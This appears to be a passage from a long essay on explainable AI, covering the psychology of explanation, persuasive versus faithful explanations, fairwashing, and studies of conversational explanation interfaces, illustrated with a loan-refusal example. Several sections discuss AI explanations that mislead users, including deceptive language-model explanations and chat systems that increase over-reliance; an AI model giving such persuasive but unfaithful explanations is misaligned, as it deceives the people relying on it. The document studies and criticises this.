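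People also prefer causes that somebody intended. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road, and varied whether someone had sprayed the road on purpose, someone had spilled water by mistake, or a storm had wetted it. Participants rated the deliberate act the best explanation and the storm the worst. People also tend to pick causes they disapprove of. When Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne told participants about a man who had made several stops on his way home, they were more likely to name a stop they thought inappropriate, such as buying a burger, as a cause than a visit to his parents. A clerk who knew that Ana had walked out of her last job might cite her job for this reason, even though the model has no information about how she left it.

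Other criteria are easier to defend, because they depend on how the causes work. Peter Lipton argues that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose that a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature, and only if it has one of two mutations. The temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because the other mutation would have done as well. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this idea into a measure of responsibility:

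responsibility = 1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this cause would alter the outcome. For Ana, N is 0 for her debt and 0 for her job, so both have full responsibility. Ben, who has all four faults, would need to put one right before any other could decide his case, so each scores 1/2. Testing his faults one at a time had suggested, wrongly, that none of them mattered. The measure also matches human judgement fairly well. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams count triangles in a picture and rate each member's responsibility for winning or losing, and a version of this formula predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did.

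Ana's two faults tie on responsibility, so the clerk could compare their robustness, the extent to which a cause would still have produced the outcome if other things had been different. High debt leads to a refusal in six of the eight possible combinations of the other three facts, and the lack of a stable job does so in five. This gives him a reason to cite her debt based on the model rather than on what Ana would like to hear.

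Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence adds three criteria for judging an explanation. People accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe, cites few causes, and accounts for many events. The first criterion is the riskiest for AI systems, because an explanation often needs to correct a user's beliefs about the model. Doctors would have found it hard to believe that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, yet they needed to know this before relying on its predictions.

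### The pull of a single cause

Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested Thagard's theory with stories such as that of Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant, and another was that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation higher, both when asked how good each explanation was and when asked how probable it was.

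The result cannot show that people value simplicity for its own sake, because participants might have been choosing the likelier explanation. Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that three separate misfortunes are usually less likely to occur together than one pregnancy. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how likely each separate cause was, and their estimates implied that the simple explanation was the more probable one in every story.

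To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented an alien, Treda, with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two others cause one symptom each. In her second experiment, 144 participants chose the most satisfying explanation, knowing how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Lombrozo varied these numbers so that the pair of diseases ranged from 15 times less likely than the single disease to 10 times more likely. In a third experiment, 108 people saw pictures of individual aliens, some of which had tested positive, instead of written numbers.

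| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease (written numbers) | Chose the single disease (saw the cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | – |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

In the last row, each disease in the pair affected more than four-fifths of the aliens, while the single disease affected one in fifteen. About two in five people still preferred the single disease. Participants did take the numbers into account, since fewer chose the simple answer as it became less likely. Lombrozo calculates that participants in the second experiment behaved as if they had first assumed the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one, then adjusted for the evidence more or less correctly. Most could have worked out the right odds, because 69% solved a similar arithmetic problem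 on the next page.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what people remembered. At odds of 1 to 2, people in the third experiment who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Because the overestimate appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable, Lombrozo thinks the choice inflated the estimate, rather than the reverse. If people treat AI systems the same way, a letter that gives Ana's debt as the only reason would leave out her job and could also lead her to overestimate how often the lender refuses people because of debt.

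The preference weakened when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for participants. At odds of 2 to 3, telling them how many aliens had both diseases cut the share who chose the single disease from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one cut it only to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. A system that offers rival explanations might therefore do better to give the probability of each as a whole than to urge users to think about probability.

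These participants were small groups of university students reasoning about imaginary diseases, and people do not always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults, whose preference for simplicity was strongest when they chose between one cause and two causes to explain two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. Lim (2018) proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, and reports five studies that support this. A refusal letter has a single, simple outcome, so on Lim's account applicants may be especially satisfied with a single reason.

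### Explaining a claim makes people believe it

Explaining something tends to make it more believable, even without a preference for one kind of explanation over another. A review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler's account is that people temporarily assume the possibility is true in order to explain it, then look at the evidence from that point of view and give less attention to alternatives. Hirt describes typical experiments, in which people explain how a hypothetical future event might happen and then rate it more likely than people who have not explained it.

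In those experiments the participants produced the explanations. Someone who reads an AI system's explanation does less of the work, so the effect might be weaker. But Tešić and Hahn describe research showing that providing an explanation also raises confidence in what it explains, and that simple explanations are more likely to be believed. If this carries over to AI systems, an explanation of a wrong answer will tend to make that answer more credible.

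### What Miller's advice permits

Miller concludes from these studies that if a system's goal is to report the most likely causes, it can use simplicity, generality and coherence to choose among them. If the goal is to create trust, he says, these criteria should count "beside or even above likelihood". He even allows that a system might choose an action less likely to achieve its goal, and so worse for the user, because the reasons for it are fewer and more familiar.

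Miller also holds that truth is necessary for a good explanation, though not sufficient. Whether this limits the advice about trust depends on what he means by truth. In a footnote, he counts a fact as meeting the condition if it is true or if the explainee considers it likely. A letter giving Ana's lack of savings as the reason would meet this condition because she would find it likely, even though the model does not use savings.

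The advice also has different consequences for different kinds of question. Nobody could rerun the Challenger launch with sound seals, so investigators had to weigh explanations that might be true. An investigator who prefers a simple explanation to a slightly likelier one takes a small risk of being wrong. But the lender can rerun its model with any fact about Ana changed, so for most purposes it can find out whether high debt contributed to her refusal. Ranking simplicity or coherence above likelihood would then mean giving Ana a reason that the lender knew, or could easily have discovered, was false.

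One research project that Miller praises shows how a system might end up giving explanations because people find them convincing. Bekele and colleagues built a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. People tend to explain things by inherent features, such as age or hair colour, and find such explanations natural. To make its explanations more acceptable, the system cites inherent features when it decides that the photographs show different people, and clothing or a backpack when it decides they show the same person. Miller notes that nobody had yet evaluated the system. Because the verdict determines which kind of feature the system cites, it would still favour mentioning clothing even if it had matched two photographs mainly on hair.

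Weld and Bansal draw on the same psychology but leave open the ethical question of whether an explaining system should exploit human biases or protect people from them. A system that exploits biases would give people the single cause they prefer, while one that protects people might, as Lombrozo's fourth experiment did, supply the number that stops them from mistakenly preferring that cause.

### Describing a model and persuading its user

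Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argues that researchers who test explanations on people can unintentionally exploit those people's biases. Herman distinguishes between a descriptive and a persuasive strategy. In the descriptive strategy, researchers choose the explanation with the highest fidelity to the model, within some chosen form such as a decision tree. In the persuasive strategy, they accept lower fidelity to better suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

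The ethical argument starts from the reasons people give for wanting explanations, which include transparency, trust and comprehension. Transparency calls for a descriptive explanation, while trust and comprehension depend on the user and so reward a persuasive one. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then beyond some point an explanation scores higher in a user study for resembling the user's mistake, even as it becomes less faithful. Publication could then spread the problem across a whole field without anyone intending it, because journals favour methods that score well and other researchers copy them. Herman offers this as a hypothesis, and the paper has no experiment to support it.

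Herman proposes two remedies. The first is to produce the explanation in two steps. A researcher might first fit a decision tree 40 questions deep, as faithfully as possible, and then cut everything below the tenth question to make it readable. Because the first tree still exists, she can measure how much fidelity the cut has cost. The second remedy is to write the user's preferences into the calculation explicitly. Herman's example is a user's conviction C, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the user trusts his own judgement over the explanation. The researcher adds this penalty to the usual one for disagreeing with the model:

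C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)².

For each case, y_user is what the user expects and y_expl is what the explanation predicts.

The loan model shows the effect of this penalty. Suppose an analyst wants to give Dev, an approved applicant, a global rule that mentions only one factor. Dev believes that the lender approves only people with a guarantor. His rule is wrong about 6 of the 16 possible applicants, while "approve anyone with low debt" is wrong about 4. But the low-debt rule disagrees with Dev about 8 applicants, so its total penalty is 4 + 8C, compared with 6 for his own rule. If C is above 1/4, Dev's rule has the lower penalty, and the analyst will give him his own mistaken belief as the explanation. In fairness to Herman, the formula is meant to make this trade-off explicit, so that someone can set C to zero. A researcher who keeps whichever rule users rate highest makes the same trade-off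 without knowing how much accuracy is lost.

Herman's distinction is less clear about length. Herman calls limits on complexity one of the most common persuasive treatments, but also allows a length limit to be part of the chosen form, which would make the most faithful tree of ten questions descriptive. The second view seems better, because giving that tree to a person who cannot follow 40 questions does not manipulate her. Whether an explanation is persuasive depends on how the explainer chooses among those that are short enough.

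### Telling selection from deception

Someone defending Miller could reply that it is not deceptive to choose among true causes according to what the listener needs. The investigator who blames the shuttle's seals leaves out the oxygen because everyone knows it was there and nobody could have done anything about it. Every explanation leaves out most causes, so if omission were deceptive in itself, no explanation could be honest.

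This reply is right about the oxygen, but a lender could also use it to defend a letter that gives only the true reason Ana is least likely to contest. Telling the two cases apart requires more than the explainee's reaction, since either explanation may satisfy her.

One test has two parts. First, the explainer checks each cited cause against the model, for instance by changing it and rerunning the model, which rules out the letter about savings. Second, he tells the explainee which causes he left out and sees whether she changes any prediction about the model or any plan she based on the explanation. An engineer who hears about the oxygen will not redesign the shuttle. But if Ana learns that a stable job would also have got her the loan, she may well drop her plan to spend two years paying off debt. The letter that cites only her debt therefore fails the second part, although everything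 in it is true.

Researchers could test whether a selected explanation misleads people by giving it to one group and giving another group the same explanation plus the omitted causes. Both groups would predict the model's decisions in new cases and state how confident they were. If the first group predicted worse but was just as confident, the selection would have misled them. A long list of causes might confuse the second group and hide the difference, so it would be better to reveal the omitted causes one at a time. The test also requires someone who knows the omitted causes. Users don't know them, and for many large networks the developers don't either.

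### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

The first part of the test matters most when an explainer has something to hide. Suppose another lender's model refuses everyone born abroad. Of 100 applicants, it refuses the 20 born abroad, 18 of whom have no domestic credit history. It approves the other 80, 4 of whom also have none. The lender fits a surrogate and publishes this rule: "We refuse applicants who have no domestic credit history." The rule gives the same decision as the model for 94 of the 100 applicants. It is simple and fits what people expect of lenders, but it is false because the model does not use credit history.

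In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice fairwashing. They showed that a search through many simple rules can find some that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. The following year, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani reported an experiment in which misleading explanations of this kind led domain experts to trust a black box they had good reason to reject. A high fidelity score offers little protection against such explanations. Changing an applicant's place of birth and running the model again would immediately expose the lender, but only a regulator, a court or an employee is likely to be able to do this.

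### Convincing explanations in good faith

An explanation can do harm even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a class. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a short explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The two tasks and four versions made eight groups of 40 people. Each person made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

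The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. But having any explanation mattered more than how persuasive it was. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw predictions alone. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off in the extreme version, perhaps because participants found it overdone. The study detected no difference in accuracy between the four versions.

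Explanations led people to follow the AI more often but did not improve their accuracy, even though the AI was usually right. A further analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result fits Koehler's account, in which considering how a claim could be true is enough to make it seem more credible.

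Persuasive wording brought no benefit on other measures either. People took much longer to decide after reading the extreme version, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared. About 30% of those who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, though this difference could be due to chance.

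Participants could not ask GPT-4o questions, and it was no longer among the newest models by the time the experiment ended. The researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect very different results, but they have not tested this on people. They also did not check whether the explanations were faithful, though each one did argue for the prediction GPT-4o had made, which is what the researchers mean by good faith. Explanations written to deceive may be worse. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

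An explanation can be both convincing and informative. David Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn the output of standard explanation methods into stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the raw output, and users who read stories based on SHAP scores also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. Martens and colleagues measured understanding separately, so they could tell that the stories had informed people as well as pleased them.

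### The letter an American lender has to send

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary has long advised that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This fits the psychology of explanation, because lenders must select reasons and are advised to keep the list short.

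The commentary is much stricter about how the lender selects reasons. The lender may cite only factors it actually considered, and if it uses a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the true reason even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. An applicant might well find "low income" more convincing than "age of automobile", but the lender may not substitute it just because it fits her beliefs better.

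The letter about savings would break this rule, even if Ana readily believed it. The letter that cites only her debt would probably break it too, because her employment contributed just as much to the refusal. A compliant notice would give both reasons. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice need not tell Ana that fixing either one would have been enough. She could reasonably conclude that she has to fix both.

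## Explanation as a conversation

A letter gives Ana no way to ask the lender whether she has to fix one fault or both. Miller, Weld and Bansal all recommend conversation because of cases like hers.

Much of the theory behind this idea comes from the psychologist Denis Hilton. In his conversational model, an explainer first finds the cause of an event and then fills a gap in someone's knowledge. The explainer can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. If Ana already suspects that her debt counted against her and wonders whether anything else did, a letter that correctly cites her debt doesn't answer her question. The lender has to know what her question is, and often the only way to find out is to let her ask it.

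### What listeners read into an explanation

Hilton held that explanations follow the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four maxims. Weld and Bansal suggest the maxims may also apply to explanations from AI systems. Each maxim rules out a different kind of bad letter to Ana.

- Quality: state only what is true and supported by evidence. A letter that blamed her lack of savings would break this maxim.
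- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. A letter that cited only her debt would give too little to someone deciding what to do next.
- Relation: keep to what is relevant. A letter that mentioned her guarantor would break this maxim, because the guarantor made no difference.
- Manner: be clear and avoid ambiguity. A letter that listed her debt and her job without making clear whether she has to fix both would break this one.

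Grice used the maxims to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker says. They assume that the speaker is following the maxims and draw conclusions from that. If the lender cites only Ana's debt, she will conclude that her job didn't matter, because the lender would otherwise have mentioned it. If her job did matter, she will have a false belief even though what the lender said was true.

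The same assumption helps explain the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones, as in Tetlock's experiments with the student David. A program that prints every feature with its weight, even when that weight is close to zero, may cause the same mistake.

What Ana needs from the explanation depends on what she wants to do, so the lender cannot determine from the maxims how long it should be. If she is planning her next application, she needs to know that either change would be enough. If she suspects a clerical error, she needs the facts the lender recorded about her. If she can ask questions, the lender can keep each answer short without guessing which of these she wants.

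### How people explain things to each other

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied how such conversations run in practice. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, supreme court transcripts, chatbot conversations and question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They labelled each stretch of text by hand, for instance as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and worked out which moves could follow which.

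In the resulting protocol, a dialogue usually opens with a question. The explainer either answers it or asks what the explainee means. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. Disputing it opens an argument inside the explanation, and the other party either concedes or replies with a counter-argument. The explanation can then resume, and the two parties can repeat the cycle as often as they like. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

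In the transcripts, people argued in most kinds of conversation with other people but hardly ever with chatbots. If this holds for AI systems that explain decisions, users may not challenge wrong explanations that they would challenge if a person gave them. But the transcripts predate today's language models, and people may have seen no point in arguing with a program that couldn't argue back.

Most kinds of dialogue were more likely to end with an explanation than with confirmation that it had been understood. The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed that an explanation should lead into an examination, in which the explainer tests whether the explainee has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination stage in their data, so their protocol relies on the explainee's acknowledgement, which is weak evidence of understanding. Ana might reply "I see" after wrongly concluding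 that the lender never lends to people with high debt. Asking her to predict the decision about another applicant would be less like ordinary conversation but more likely to reveal her mistake.

The researchers then tested the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. Software predicted an opponent's plans from his moves and where he was looking. A hidden researcher put the predictions and the reasons for them into words, while the players believed they were chatting with the software. In one exchange, the player disputed a prediction and insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The researcher conceded the point and cited the opponent's latest gaze.

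Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, participants broke its rules by making overlapping moves, such as starting an argument before getting an answer to a follow-up question. But the hidden researcher was following the protocol, so half of each dialogue was bound to fit it. The experiment also did not test whether the explanations were true or helped anyone to win. The protocol allows an explainer to concede or resist an argument but doesn't specify which is right, so a system could follow it perfectly while agreeing with whatever the user believed.

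### Seven ways to follow up

A user cannot tell whether a simplified explanation omits something important, so Weld and Bansal want a conversation in which she can ask for more detail until she is satisfied. They list seven things she should be able to do after the first explanation. The table applies them to the lender.

| Follow-up | An example from the loan model | Where the answer comes from |
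| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the foil | Why did you refuse me when you approved Cara? | the model's decisions on both applicants |
| Ask for more detail, perhaps about some cases only | How do you treat people with a clean record? | a more complex surrogate, or the model itself |
| Ask for the rationale | Which past applicants led the model to this? | the training data |
| Ask how sensitive the decision is | What is the smallest change that would get me the loan? | reruns of the model |
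| Change the vocabulary | Can you explain this by monthly repayments instead of debt? | a new surrogate |
| Change the input | What if my guarantor withdrew? | a rerun of the model |
| Adjust the model | Stop accepting guarantors. | an edit to the model |

Rerunning the model gives a definite answer about one case, while a more detailed surrogate is still an approximation. Changing the input can also help someone contest a decision, as in Weld and Bansal's example of a defendant who points out that a court has overturned one of the drunk-driving convictions on his record.

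They illustrate the process with a neural network that classifies pictures as dogs or fish. It correctly labels a picture as a fish, and the user asks why. LIME highlights the parts of the picture that mattered, and the user worries that the network is relying on the background instead of the fish. She asks for the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. These contain sea anemones, which supports her suspicion, but they also suggest that the network has learned to recognise a clownfish. She then removes the background from the picture, resubmits it and checks the new explanation.

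The last step is the most informative because it tests her suspicion on the network itself. If the network still answers "fish", the background in this picture was not necessary for that answer. But the background might be enough by itself to produce it, and she would have to submit a picture of anemones without a fish to find out. Weld and Bansal used English sentences only to make the example readable, and think a graphical interface would probably work better.

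### Drilling down into the loan model

Suppose the lender gives Ana a chat window. The program behind it has fitted a one-factor surrogate to the model, so it first answers that low debt decides who gets a loan. Ana knows that Cara got a loan despite high debt, so she asks about Cara. The program then fits a more detailed rule, under which the lender approves people who have a clean record and either a stable job or low debt. This rule is right about Ana and Cara, but it implies that the lender would refuse Dev, who got a loan despite a flawed record. When Ana asks about Dev, the program gives the full rule, which also approves anyone with a guarantor and low debt, and which is right about all three people.

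The conversation went well because Ana happened to know Cara and Dev. The low-debt rule is wrong about 4 of the 15 other possible applicants. If she had asked about three of those 15 at random, the chance of meeting none of the four errors would have been

(11/15) × (10/14) × (9/13) ≈ 36%.

The second rule's errors are harder to find. It is wrong about 2 of the 14 applicants who remain after Ana and Cara, so three random questions would miss both errors 60% of the time. If a surrogate matched 99% of a large model's decisions, thirty random questions would reveal no errors about 74% of the time. The more accurate a simplification is, the less likely a user is to find its remaining errors by chance.

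Ana can do better than asking at random by changing one fact about her own case at a time, which gives her four questions. If she had a stable job, the model would approve her but the low-debt rule would not, so that question exposes the first error. None of the four exposes the error in the second rule. She may never need to know about that error, but if she paid off her debt and then missed a payment, the second rule would wrongly predict a refusal. Which questions she should ask depends on how she will use the answers.

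All of this assumes that the program runs the model to answer her. Suppose it uses the low-debt surrogate instead. When she asks what would happen if she had a stable job, it answers that the lender would still refuse her. This is false, but it agrees with the first explanation, which will probably make her more confident in both. The answers to further questions would also agree with one another, so she could discover the error only from evidence outside the conversation, such as Cara's loan.

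Asking for more detail therefore reveals what a simplification hides only if the user asks about a case where the simplification and the model disagree, and the program computes its answer from the model. Stopping when the user is satisfied is also a poor rule. Many of Lombrozo's participants were satisfied with a single cause even when a combination of two was more probable, and people like them might stop after the first answer.

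### From a question to an answer

People who use explanation tools at work want to be able to talk to them. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-five of the 26 disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis.

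The interviewees also described the system they wanted. Twenty-four wanted to use it without writing commands, and 24 wanted it to report how accurate its explanations were. Twenty-three wanted it to remember earlier questions, 21 wanted answers in real time, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. The last wish is understandable, since only 11 of them understood the technical details of LIME and none understood those of any other method. But many users would then depend on a choice they could not check. These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find frustrating, but they cannot show that a conversation would help them understand a model.

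Lakkaraju and colleagues sketch a system in which one component interprets the question, another runs an explanation method and a third puts the result into words, all behind a graphical interface. An early working example was TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023. It used a language model trained to translate each question into a formal command.

Errors can enter at every step, starting with the translation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports that TalkToModel translated at most 76.8% of questions correctly. Newer systems give a general-purpose language model a list of functions and let it choose which to run. Barbu and colleagues tested six recent models in this role on 343 turns of conversation about a program that predicts heart disease. The best model responded correctly to 90% of the turns, and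 the worst to 72%. A correct response could mean running the right function on the right patient, or identifying that no function applied.

Some of the errors would be easy to miss. When the user did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without indicating this. With the same error in the lender's chat window, Ana might receive an accurate explanation of someone else's refusal. The benchmark includes many deliberately awkward requests, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. But exploring a decision in detail takes several questions. If a system interprets each question correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will interpret five in a row correctly only 59% of the time.

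The next step is to choose a method and run it. Suppose Ana asks which of her faults mattered most. LIME gives her debt more weight than her job, while Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility ranks them equally. The program can interpret her question correctly and still give either answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that a method's settings can greatly affect the result, and that there are few ways to judge its quality. Adding a conversation does not make the method more faithful.

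Finally, the system has to put the result into words. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary dialogue about a model that predicts lung cancer. The system attributes some women's high predicted risk to smoking and living in a large city, and expresses high confidence in these reasons because the explanation has high fidelity. But high fidelity alone doesn't justify this confidence. When the user is surprised that the city matters, the system reports that changing this input can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 women. This answer is better because it comes from the model, and it also shows that changing the city would not have altered the prediction for the other 11.

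Fixed sentences are safer than a language model's freely written answers, which may misstate a result, but they can't adapt to the conversation. Barbu and colleagues show results in fixed templates. Their language model chooses which functions to run and writes a sentence about what it will do, but it never receives the output. They designed the system this way to keep patients' data private, and it also prevents the model from garbling the output. Users can see which functions the system ran, so an attentive user could notice that it had looked up the wrong patient.

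### Clicking on questions or reading everything

Users' preferences are a poor guide to whether conversational explanations work. Most of TalkToModel's test users preferred it to a dashboard, a screen where users click to open charts and explanations. But in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) object that studies of such systems relied mainly on users' opinions and seldom tested what users had understood. They therefore ran an experiment to test users' understanding.

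Participants learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first predicted the incomes of several people without help, which measured how well they could do by intuition. They then studied examples with explanations. One group clicked on ready-made questions and saw the answers in a chat window, while the other received all the same answers at once in a written report. Finally, both groups saw the original cases again and predicted the model's output without explanations.

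The two groups started out about equal. At the end, the group that had asked questions was significantly better at predicting the model's behavior, after adjusting for case difficulty. They did not rate their own understanding any higher and were no more confident, so in this study the conversation taught people something without making them overestimate what they had learned.

The weakness of this result is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded anyone who justified a final answer by "work-life balance", an irrelevant attribute they had added to catch people who weren't paying attention. But the irrelevant detail might also have misled people who were paying attention, as in Tetlock's experiments. If one version of the explanations misled more people this way, excluding them would have distorted the comparison.

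The researchers also compared the questions of the 15 participants who improved most with those of the 15 who improved least. The best learners asked more questions. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if a particular attribute changed. The others more often started with a particular attribute. Offering an overview first might therefore help users learn, but diligent people may simply both ask more and learn more. Both groups rated the answers about changing an attribute as the least useful, even though the best learners had asked for them often. Designers who keep only the explanations that users rate highly might therefore remove some that help them learn.

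### Conversation and over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment on loan decisions, in which the model, unlike Ana's, only gave advice. In the experiment, 306 people judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time and could change their decisions. One group saw only the advice, and four other groups also had access to explanations.

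All four groups could use the same five methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details. One group had a dashboard with a tab for each method. Another had a chat window with buttons for choosing questions, and a third had a similar chat that also referred to the reasons they had given for their first decision. The last group could type anything to an agent built on the language model GPT-4. The two right-hand columns of the table cover cases where a participant at first disagreed with the AI.

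| Version | Final decision correct | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat that used the participant's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

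Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, people who saw only its advice kept their answer more than half of the time, while those who talked to GPT-4 kept it in just over one case in ten. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this than the dashboard group. People who used the chat with buttons were significantly better at accepting correct advice than the advice-only group. But the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not significant.

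The paper's abstract also claims that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests do not support this. Participants who used the chats with buttons gave slightly higher ratings on some measures, though none of the differences in understanding or trust between them and the dashboard group was statistically significant. Participants also spent longer with the conversational versions, an average of 52 minutes with the basic chat and 62 with GPT-4, compared with 34 with the dashboard.

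He and colleagues report that the GPT-4 group had a worse objective understanding of the model than the other groups with explanations. To measure this, they asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of what had influenced the AI. Matching SHAP's ranking is different from understanding the AI. A participant who understood that the AI was relying on the wrong feature, and therefore used another, would have scored badly.

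The evidence of over-reliance is stronger because it is based on what people did. He and colleagues suggest the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, participants who reported more understanding and trust tended to over-rely more. GPT-4's fluent answers may have strengthened the illusion, but the researchers added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the study, so this result needs repeating.

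### When the static version is already good

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger et al., 2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's mistakes. The 42 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental service would rent out in a given hour, with help from an inherently interpretable model similar to the one that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made visible errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds.

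Everyone saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction. To help them read the graphs, half could question an assistant built on a language model, and the other half had a written list of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, they made more predictions without either kind of help and answered questions about the model.

| | Assistant | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
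| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups made better predictions than the model, whose average error was 120.6, but this may have been due to common sense about cycling or to the feedback. There was no group without help, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of help was useful. Kruschel and colleagues plan to include such a group in their full study. They doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but with only about 20 people in each group, they could have reliably detected only a large difference.

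Barbu and colleagues took particular care to separate the effect of conversation from that of the explanations. Five people with backgrounds in health each studied a decision tree that predicted heart disease, using both a chat system and a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods. Ten people had taken part, but the researchers excluded the other five for not completing the study properly, and they rightly drew no statistical conclusions from those who remained.

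The most interesting difference arose when participants had to find the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat system, which gave them the result for that patient. With the dashboard, all five mistook a global explanation for a local one and named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the rankings for that patient and for all patients in neighbouring panels, and two participants said they weren't sure which one the question meant.

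The chat system caused a different confusion. One participant, when asked what kind of model made the predictions, named the language model running the conversation instead of the decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may take the fluency of the answers as evidence that the predictions are good. All three participants interviewed afterwards recommended combining the two interfaces.

### Why the experiments disagree

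The experiments compared conversation with different alternatives. Mindlin and colleagues compared it with a report that presented everything at once, and found that conversation worked better. A study by He and colleagues compared it with a dashboard that already let people choose one explanation at a time, and found no clear gain in understanding. The benefit may therefore come from letting people ask for information one portion at a time, with or without a chat window. This would fit the earlier finding that people take in more of a detailed explanation when they can open it step by step.

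They also measured different skills. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict what the model would do, while He and colleagues asked them to decide whether its advice was right. Ana could learn to predict every decision the lender makes without learning whether the decisions are sensible. An explanation can therefore improve people's predictions without improving their judgment of the advice, and can even worsen that judgment by making the advice more persuasive.

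The way people asked their questions may matter too. Ready-made questions avoid the errors a language model can make when it interprets typed ones, and they remind people of things they might not have thought to ask. This may be one reason the free conversation with GPT-4 had no advantage over the buttons, although the two versions also worded their answers differently.

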